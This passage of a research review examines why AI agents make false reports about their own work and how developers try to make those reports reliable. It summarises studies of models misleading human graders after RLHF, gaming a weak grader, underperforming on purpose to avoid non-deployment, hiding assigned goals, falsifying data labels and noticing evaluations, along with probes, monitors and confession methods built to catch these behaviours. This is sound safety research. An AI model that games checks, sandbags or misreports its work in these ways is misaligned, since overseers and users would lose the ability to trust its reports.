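which is positive exactly when p > t. The table shows the expected score for answering at four penalties.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

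Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They also explain why models get facts wrong. A model can learn from text what a birthday looks like, but a birthday that appears only once in the text follows no pattern the model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that the model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays before any further training, even if the text contains no errors. A new model's own error rate is even harder to learn, because most of its training text was written before the model existed.

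*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same researchers, compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. A developer who chose on accuracy alone would pick the model that makes more errors.

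The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same 4,326 questions with the scoring rule written into each one. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. At penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

Changing the incentive in the question therefore didn't stop the guessing. The models may have learned the habit in training, or they may have been too confident in their answers to treat them as guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can also give wrong answers without guessing, by repeating common human misconceptions. A penalty does little to stop a model from repeating a misconception that it holds with 95% confidence.

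The link from benchmarks to behaviour is also indirect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the research, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause the false answers. The experiment with four models changed their instructions, not their training. A stronger test would compare two copies of one model, one trained with the penalty and one without it.

Right-or-wrong scoring explains guessed answers better than it explains false claims of completion. When a benchmark runs tests on an agent's code, a failed patch scores zero whether the agent's last message is "all done" or "I couldn't fix this". This scoring encourages the agent to submit something but gives it no reason to claim falsely that the patch works.

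### Graders who cannot check the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists RLHF among the causes of overconfidence, on the grounds that graders reward confident replies whether or not they are correct.

Suppose that an agent has failed a task. A grader gives 1 point for a report of success that looks genuine, 0 for one that turns out to be false, and h for an honest admission of failure. If the grader catches false reports with probability d, a false report earns 1 − d on average. It pays better than honesty whenever

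d < 1 − h.

If an honestly reported failure earns 0.3, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false reports to make honesty the better policy. Advani's AI judges did little better than chance at identifying false successes, so they would probably catch far fewer than that.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tested part of this. People had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer, and the researchers did not ask the models to mislead anyone. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about long passages and 18 points more often on programming problems.

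The experiment used old models and tested their answers, not their reports about their own work. A report of success is probably easier to fake than an answer, though, because it takes only one sentence. But RLHF can help when graders know the truth. Kalai and colleagues list it among the methods that have reduced invented facts, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which an informed grader can recognise. They also reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RLHF and less so afterwards.

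### Missing records

A reasoning model writes out its working before it replies. To save space, the software around it may delete that working before the user's next message. If the user then asks how the model reached its answer, the model has to infer the method from the answer alone.

Transluce suggested this as one reason for o3's excuses about code it had never run, and it fits the conversations well. If a model's earlier reply contains a specific number and no sign of how it got there, the model could reasonably infer that a program produced it. That inference will often be right in other conversations, where the model does have such a program.

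Missing records could explain o3's excuses, but not why it claimed to have run code. This explanation also hasn't been tested directly. A tester could restore the deleted reasoning in half of a set of conversations and ask the same question in all of them. If invented explanations became rare in that half, the missing records were the cause; if they stayed common, the model was inventing them for some other reason.

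### Leniency towards one's own work

A model may judge its own work too kindly even when it can see the whole record. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias. Their experiment on ten models (though they name eleven) varied both where an action appeared in the conversation and which model had actually produced it.

The clearest measurement comes from the software patches, because tests could show which ones worked:

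| Where the patch appeared | AUROC for the model's own patches | AUROC for another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | 0.99 | not given |
| The model's previous reply | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| The same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The models could still judge a patch well in the later two positions if another model had written it, but they became lenient when they had just written it themselves. This leniency mainly raised the ratings of bad patches, perhaps because the ratings of good ones had less room to rise.

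Just naming the writer of a patch usually changed average ratings by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. In a separate test, seven of the ten ranked models judged an essay they hadn't written more harshly when the conversation presented it as their own. So the bias isn't a general preference for anything labeled as the model's own work.

In the email and computer-use tasks, models sometimes rated an action as much less risky when it was their own. Such sharp drops in the rating were five to ten times as common as sharp rises. Allowing more hidden reasoning did not consistently help.

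Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's commitment to choices they have already made, but they don't establish what causes it in the model. Their tasks were short, so they don't know how strong the effect is in long jobs. The effect also can't explain most of the overconfidence in software repair. Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh instance review each patch, and the ratings were still far too high, even though Khullar's models showed no leniency under that arrangement.

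Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether models prefer their own patches. The table gives the average stated chance that a patch worked.

| Judge | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. GPT's patches probably were better, since GPT also succeeded more often on the full set of 100 tasks. That is a simpler explanation for GPT's ratings than self-preference, which is how the researchers interpret them. After allowing for the judges' shared preference, the models favour their own work by an average of only about 2 points, which is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 25.

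The two studies are therefore compatible. A model may show little favour to its own patch when reviewing it in a new conversation, but still judge a patch leniently when it has just finished writing it.

### Correcting other people's errors

In a related experiment, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models a question with a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 is 3". The same wrong answer appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue.

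Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error seems to be its own rather than the user's. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when the error seems to be its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. On test items ranging from trivial sums to real mistakes from longer mathematical solutions, the average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

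The models often had the knowledge to correct themselves. When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. The likely cause is that the examples used to turn a base model into an assistant are mostly finished answers. In several common sets of these examples, the median answer contained no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, compared with 170 in one set written by reasoning models. Training a model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, which is good evidence that training content matters.

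*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) offers a similar explanation. Chat training gives a model a lot of practice responding to users and tools but very little rejecting steps in its own reasoning. A model told to audit its reasoning tends to redo the calculation without identifying the faulty step. In a mathematics test with only 30 trials per condition, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted a false claim 83.3% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or a memory file.

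The size of the blind spot depends on an artificial setup. A model has an obvious reason to reply to a wrong answer in a user's message, but when a complete answer ends its own message, the only obvious next step is to stop. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears, and limits the claim to conversational role.

Planted errors are also unlike real ones. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to spot most of the others, whoever appeared to have made them. For ordinary mistakes, lack of knowledge may therefore be a bigger problem than the blind spot. The blind spot should also matter less for newer reasoning models, which often begin a correction with "wait"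 unprompted.

### What a model can observe about itself

People usually give weight to what others say about their own thoughts, because nobody else can observe those thoughts. Whether a language model's reports about itself deserve similar weight depends on whether it can introspect, meaning that it has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. One test is whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than another model given the same information.

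In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model can have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character it would write in reply to a given prompt. They trained another model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself more accurately. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions largely followed the change. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, not on harder ones such as predicting features of a long story.

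In a 2025 study of 21 open models, Siyuan Song and colleagues asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, then compared its answer with the probabilities it gave the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a closely similar model. Binder's results may differ because those models, unlike Song's, were specially trained to predict their own behavior.

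The evidence that a model has an advantage in judging its own errors is weak. Kadavath and colleagues found a slight advantage, but *Generalized Correctness Models* found none. At best, a model seems to judge its own errors slightly better than another model of similar ability with the same history to learn from. An outsider with a long record of the model's results might easily do better than the model.

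Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. Kaddour and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models have a limited but working ability to introspect.

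Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to self-reports about mistakes. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model's answer apparently depended on some trace of what it had been about to write, and altering that trace could make the answer wrong.

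A model that notices an injected concept may still not know why an answer went wrong. *Did the Model Use That?* comes closer to testing this by asking models whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini answered yes in 71% of the cases where the suggestion had changed its answer and in 65% of the cases where it hadn't. At those rates, if suggestions influence one answer in 20, a "yes" is right about 5% of the time, so the model's report adds almost no information.

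*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* suggests that models contain information about their own reliability that doesn't reach their reports. If so, training may help them use that information when they report.

### Imitation of human explanations

Models learn from text in which people explain their actions, so they could produce a human-sounding explanation whatever had happened. For example, in a study published in 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn to do in school.

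That is fairly strong evidence that models borrow human explanations, but much weaker evidence that they borrow human excuses. To test this directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text with and without people blaming others for their failures, then compare how the models explain their own failures. No well-known study seems to have done this, and filtering every excuse out of a training set would be very hard.

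Some evidence suggests that models don't simply copy what people say after a failure. After the puzzle in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the researchers told six frontier models the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. In 603 sessions, the models blamed the text or the set-up only 4 times, which is less often than one would expect if they were copying people's excuses.

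The models may instead have been copying apologies, which later training tends to favour in an assistant. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations but was also the model most affected by the bias it described. Of its 114 explanations, 68 used some form of the word "stereotype", in many cases apparently about its own reasoning. The study concludes that such explanations are plausible text rather than a readout of the process behind the judgment. However, it used one puzzle with no broken tool or careless user to blame, so it can't rule out that models imitate excuses in tasks where there is someone or something to blame.

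### Telling a lie from a mistake

Any of these causes can lead a system to make a false report that it believes, so a tester who suspects a lie needs separate evidence of what the system believed at the time.

#### Comparing the report with beliefs elicited elsewhere

*The MASK Benchmark* pressures a model to say something false, asks about the same fact in neutral conditions, and compares the two answers. To apply this test to an agent's report on a particular job, a tester has to include the record of that job with the neutral question. The tester can copy the conversation up to the agent's closing message and ask the copy, "Which of these files exist on the disk?" If the copy correctly answers "none" and the original reports that it saved them all, the agent had access to the correct information.

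A model that contradicts itself in this way isn't necessarily lying. Claude Opus 4 rated some leaks as far less risky when they were its own, and Tsui's models could correct "1 + 1 is 3" for a user but let it stand in their own reply. Both would count as dishonest if the only test were whether a statement matches a belief elicited elsewhere. But the word "Wait" was often enough to get the right answer from Tsui's models, which looks more like a failure to use knowledge than an attempt to hide it. Khullar and colleagues likewise warn that a model's leniency toward its own harmful actions may not be decisive evidence of scheming.

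Changing what the agent stands to gain can help distinguish lies from mistakes. The tester runs the same failed job many times, and in half the runs the instructions reward a report of success. If the agent's neutral answers stay correct but false reports become much more common in the rewarded half, lying is the better explanation. An agent that doesn't know it has failed should make about as many false reports in both halves, unless the reward also makes it check its work less carefully. Neither test would detect an agent that gives the same false answer everywhere.

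#### Reading the written reasoning

The model in Bonnie's case wrote in its reasoning that it had not sent her refund. If it had then told her that the money was on its way, few people would have called that a mistake. Reasoning like this is unusually direct evidence of what information the model had, even if it doesn't fully explain what the model did next.

The absence of such a statement shows much less. In 2025 Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. OpenAI researchers reported in the same year that a model penalised in training for writing about its plans to cheat learned to leave out the plans and kept cheating. Users of commercial systems often can't see the full reasoning, because the developer shows them a summary or nothing.

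#### Looking at internal representations

Researchers who can see a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether the model is being honest. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built such probes for Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. The probes separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, in tests that included a model hiding insider trading. They caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies.

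These results are much better than any that AI judges achieved by reading the records of false successes, but the tasks were different. The researchers did not yet consider the probes good enough to rely on as a defence. A probe learns from examples labelled as honest or deceptive, and it may pick up something that merely accompanies deception in those examples, such as talk about lying. Outsiders also can't run a probe on a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

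Even a perfect lie detector would miss many false self-reports, because the system often doesn't know they are false. An agent that never checked whether a refund went through will sincerely tell the customer that her money is on the way, and a probe would find no contrary belief.

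## Methods for making self-reports more reliable

When an agent falsely claims that a refund has gone through, the simplest remedy is to have ordinary software write the report from the airline's records. Where no such record exists, users depend on the model's own report. Researchers have tried correcting the model's stated confidence from outside and training it to report differently.

### Reports built from records

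An engineer first lists the claims that a report may contain, such as "refund issued", and pairs each one with a check on something the agent can't change. When the agent stops, separate software runs the checks and fills in the report. The agent may add a comment, which appears in the report marked as unchecked. With this method, the airline customer would learn that her refund was missing, whatever the agent had written.

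| Claim | Record that can test it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I issued the refund" | Payment ledger | Whether the fare rules allowed it |
| "All tests pass" | Results from a separate test run | Whether the tests cover what the user needs |
| "I saved the accounts to your drive" | File list and checksum | Whether the figures are right |
| "The essay is finished" | The file and its word count | Whether the essay is any good |
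| "The booking site was down" | Error codes from the site | Whether a second request would have worked |

A self-report has to be checked against a record that the agent can't change. An agent that can edit the tests can make them all pass by deleting the ones that fail. A database entry that the agent writes itself is only another self-report, like the many false "success" entries in Advani's simulated apps. An independent instrument can fail too, as the Therac-25's dose detectors probably did.

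Records are of little use for judging quality. A program can confirm that an essay exists and that its quotations match their sources, but not that its argument is sound. Another model could grade the essay, but that grade is an opinion and can be wrong too, so the report should label it as an opinion.

A log doesn't establish the cause of a failure, and motives are even harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that see a model's actions but not its reasoning. OpenAI expects them to catch many highly destructive acts. But if a model deliberately did poor work on safety research, its actions could look much like those of a model that lacked the ability.

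The main drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the checks. A company whose agent handles refunds and bookings may need only a dozen checks, but nobody could write them all in advance for an agent that accepts any request. Checks might also make agents more careful about what they report, which is one possible reason Advani's telecom agents made few false claims of success.

### Recalibration after the fact

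Past results can also correct a model's stated confidence. The user records the model's forecasts and their outcomes, and software replaces each new forecast with the success rate of earlier jobs that had similar forecasts. If the model gave 200 jobs a 90% chance of success and 120 succeeded, the software changes the next 90% forecast to 60%. With 200 jobs, that figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

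This is cheap once someone has graded the old jobs, but it adds no discrimination, as the rescaling of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates showed.

The correction also assumes that new tasks resemble the old ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost well calibrated on an ordinary set of questions, so a correction fitted to those would have corrected little of its large calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a more elaborate correction, training a second language model to read a first model's answers and estimate the chance that each was right. Because the second model sees the question and the answer, it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. On questions like those it was trained on, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07 and its AUROC was 0.66. On six other sets of questions, the average ECE rose to 0.24 and the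 AUROC fell to 0.58. The user also has to pay to run two models.

### Training with a calibration reward

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence became useless. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence every time and got 37% of the questions wrong would have the same scores.

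Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q with its answer. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)².

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

This might seem to invite a trick, because a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence pays no penalty. Damani and colleagues warn that training on the Brier penalty alone can lead to this. The combined reward removes the temptation. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

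p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its average reward by stating confidence q = p, as it would under the Brier score alone. That average is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

Not every proper scoring rule works in this formula. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and a stated confidence of 50%, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would score 0, which is higher, if it gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and a stated confidence of 0%.

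In training, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The table compares its results on such questions with its average over six sets of unfamiliar questions, which included trivia, science and mathematics.

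| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model judging | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

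The calibration reward lowered accuracy on familiar questions by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so the training had done more than lower its stated confidence. But an ECE of 0.21 is still large. When the model gave several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

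The results on mathematics were more mixed. After training on 15,000 maths problems, the calibration reward gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward. But it gave an AUROC of 0.67, while a second model reached 0.78. The researchers matched the second model by first training theirs on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, but that version answered only 43.8% of unfamiliar questions correctly, compared with 50.9% without the extra step.

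The method also makes replies longer. On the familiar questions, replies averaged 249 tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time), compared with 92 after ordinary training. Without the uncertainty analysis, replies averaged 113 tokens and the ECE was 0.09, so a developer could keep most of the benefit with replies only slightly longer than those after ordinary training. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis barely helped, reducing its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

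The reward requires a known right answer to every training question. The experiment used a small model and short questions, so it doesn't show that the method would make an agent's forecasts accurate on long jobs. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by keeping the Brier penalty and having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Confessions

A calibration reward scores a model's stated confidence against whether its answer was right. It doesn't train the model to admit that it broke an instruction or took a shortcut the grader missed. If a single reward covers both the work and the report, admitting the shortcut lowers the reward for the work, so training can teach the model to hide it.

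OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. The model first answers the user, and a grader scores the answer as usual. In response to a separate message, the model then writes a report, called a confession, that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A second grader scores only the honesty of the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

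A model that used a trick can therefore keep the reward for the trick and earn another for admitting it. This encourages honesty without reducing the incentive to use the trick. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal misconduct but don't prevent it.

The second grader could also be fooled, because it has no certain record of what happened. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually still be the easier way to earn the reward. A model that cheated on a programming test can cite the line of code it used to cheat, which the grader can check quickly. If a false denial fools the grader half the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts more than half of the honest confessions.

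Separation also reduces the share of false reports the grader has to catch. If an honest confession earns 0.9 on average, instead of the 0.3 assumed earlier for an admission of failure, the grader has to catch only a little over 10% of false reports, rather than 70%, for honesty to earn more than lying.

OpenAI tested the idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, such as 12 words and then 18, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the grader missed more and more of the failures. Over the same period, the confessions improved until the model reported nearly 100% of its failures.

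Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure includes cases where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of misconduct it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. The share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

According to OpenAI, most of the omissions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions therefore help more with lies than with sincere errors. A report that nothing went wrong can also be as hard to check as the work itself, since it contains no specific error to verify.

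Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had failed a requirement, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model saw a warning that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50% and gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, it often admitted the wrong answers but left out their cause, which was that it had been trying to avoid a high score.

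A confession also follows a fixed form, so it may not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while a model's written reasoning sometimes can. In many of the comparisons by Barak and colleagues, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though those tests mostly concerned the influence of hints and biases rather than misconduct.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's later models use confessions. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues wrote that they still planned to test the method at a larger scale. The safety overview in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes monitoring of all tool use but doesn't mention confessions. The case for using them has become stronger, though, because OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and in the original experiments, confessions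 worked even when a model wrote no reasoning.

### Honesty prompts and fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model directly on examples of honest replies. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared this with many other techniques at Anthropic. They used five settings in which a model gives false answers despite apparently having the right information:

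- In the *MASK* test, instructions pressured Claude Sonnet 3.7 to deny facts.
- Sonnet 3.7 also chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to intend harm.
- A specially trained version solved maths problems badly unless the prompt contained a password.
- Another followed encrypted instructions and denied knowing about them.
- A version of the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 exploited flaws in the system that graded it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed this when asked about its goals.

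The researchers trained the models on unrelated cases rather than on examples of lies from these settings, because in real use a developer may not know what a model is hiding. In one case, a car-repair assistant had instructions to play down dangerous faults, and the researchers trained the model to admit this when a user asked about deceptive instructions.

Before any treatment, the models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. The researchers chose or built the settings to produce lies, and the harmful-intent questions started at 0% by design, so this rate doesn't describe ordinary use. Fine-tuning on honest examples raised the average to 52%. Adding a prompt that announced a special mode, in which the assistant would reveal its true intentions, raised it to 65%.

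The best combination reached about 80% or more on *MASK*, the harmful-intent questions and the encrypted instructions. On the maths problems, it recovered 58% of the performance that the password unlocked. The hidden goal was the hardest to bring out. Prompting alone got honest replies 10% of the time, and fine-tuning 36%. The researchers aren't sure how much this model knows about its own goal, so they don't know the highest possible score.

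Several more complicated methods did worse. Adding random noise to the models' internal activity helped mainly in the password setting. The researchers abandoned probes of that activity after poor early results. They also tried to train a separate "honest persona" that a special marker would activate. The persona sometimes lied, and the model's ordinary replies became more honest too, so the training had not separated the two.

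A model could often tell whether its own statements were lies when it saw them quoted in a new conversation. Simply asking it gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and honesty fine-tuning and prompting raised this to 0.88. In a rough test on ordinary conversations, most of the detectors flagged about 5% of replies. Some of the flagged replies did contain errors, but at a large company this rate would produce far too many for a person to read.

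In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) got a strong effect from a very small set of examples. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. The assistant gave the right answer in one conversation and a wrong answer in the other. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal and orders to keep it secret. As a travel assistant, for example, it had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. When they questioned it afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal, while the trained version nearly always admitted it. In runs without a hidden goal, the trained version falsely admitted to having one at most 1% of the time. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its hidden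 goals, depending on the task.

The training did not stop the model from pursuing the hidden goal. The researchers also deliberately made the model less accurate on questions of that kind by training it on the wrong answers along with the admissions.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that honesty training can affect a model's ordinary work when both depend on the same weights. Its method puts the honest behaviour in a small set of extra weights that the developer switches off while the model works. This prevents side effects on the work, but it also limits any added honesty to the report.

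### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and any mistakes it made. In 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

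The ranking is a clear improvement on scoring that treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike. But it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it can't determine whether a model that is 40% sure should answer. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behaviour.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had another model flag misconduct. Astra received low-severity flags on 13.62% of the tasks and Sol on 19.46%. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that fell. OpenAI says overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success are typical of the low-severity problems that remain. It changed many parts of Astra's training at once, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

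### Honest or only honest-sounding

The main objection to training on self-reports is that a model may learn only to sound honest. It could state 70% where it used to state 90%, or apologise whenever a user asks about its work, without its reports becoming any more informative.

The experiments give good reasons to think more than the tone changed. If the model had only learned to confess, it would also have confessed when Li and colleagues gave it no hidden goal, but it almost never did. It also revealed specific details that were not in its training examples. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as many when the researchers supplied an innocent cover story. The improvement on password-locked maths in Anthropic's study is hard to explain as a change in tone, since the model had to give correct answers. With the calibration reward, discrimination improved along with calibration.

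Other results show that the learned honesty can be narrow. The model that Li and colleagues trained reported the goal in its instructions whether or not it had achieved it, so its admissions are closer to disclosing those instructions than to describing its own conduct. It also denied or refused more often when the questioning began with an open question rather than a multiple-choice one. A developer who tested only one form of question could easily overestimate how honest the model had become.

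False confessions are a risk too. Before any honesty training, Wang and colleagues had the password-locked model continue some conversations past its answer. It conceded an error for 77% of its wrong solutions, but also for 40% of its right ones. If half of the solutions were wrong, about a third of those concessions would be false. Honesty training could make this worse if it rewarded admissions without checking them, so a fair test needs enough cases where the model did nothing wrong.

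The objection is more serious when developers use an honesty method to train the model it is supposed to check. A model that loses reward whenever a lie detector flags it may learn to stop lying, or to lie in ways the detector misses. Wang and colleagues did not test this and are unsure whether such training would be practical. OpenAI's experiment with the weak grader is encouraging, but it concerned word counts, where an admitted failure is easy to verify.

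A model may also report more honestly when it recognises a test. Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Across all of Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere.
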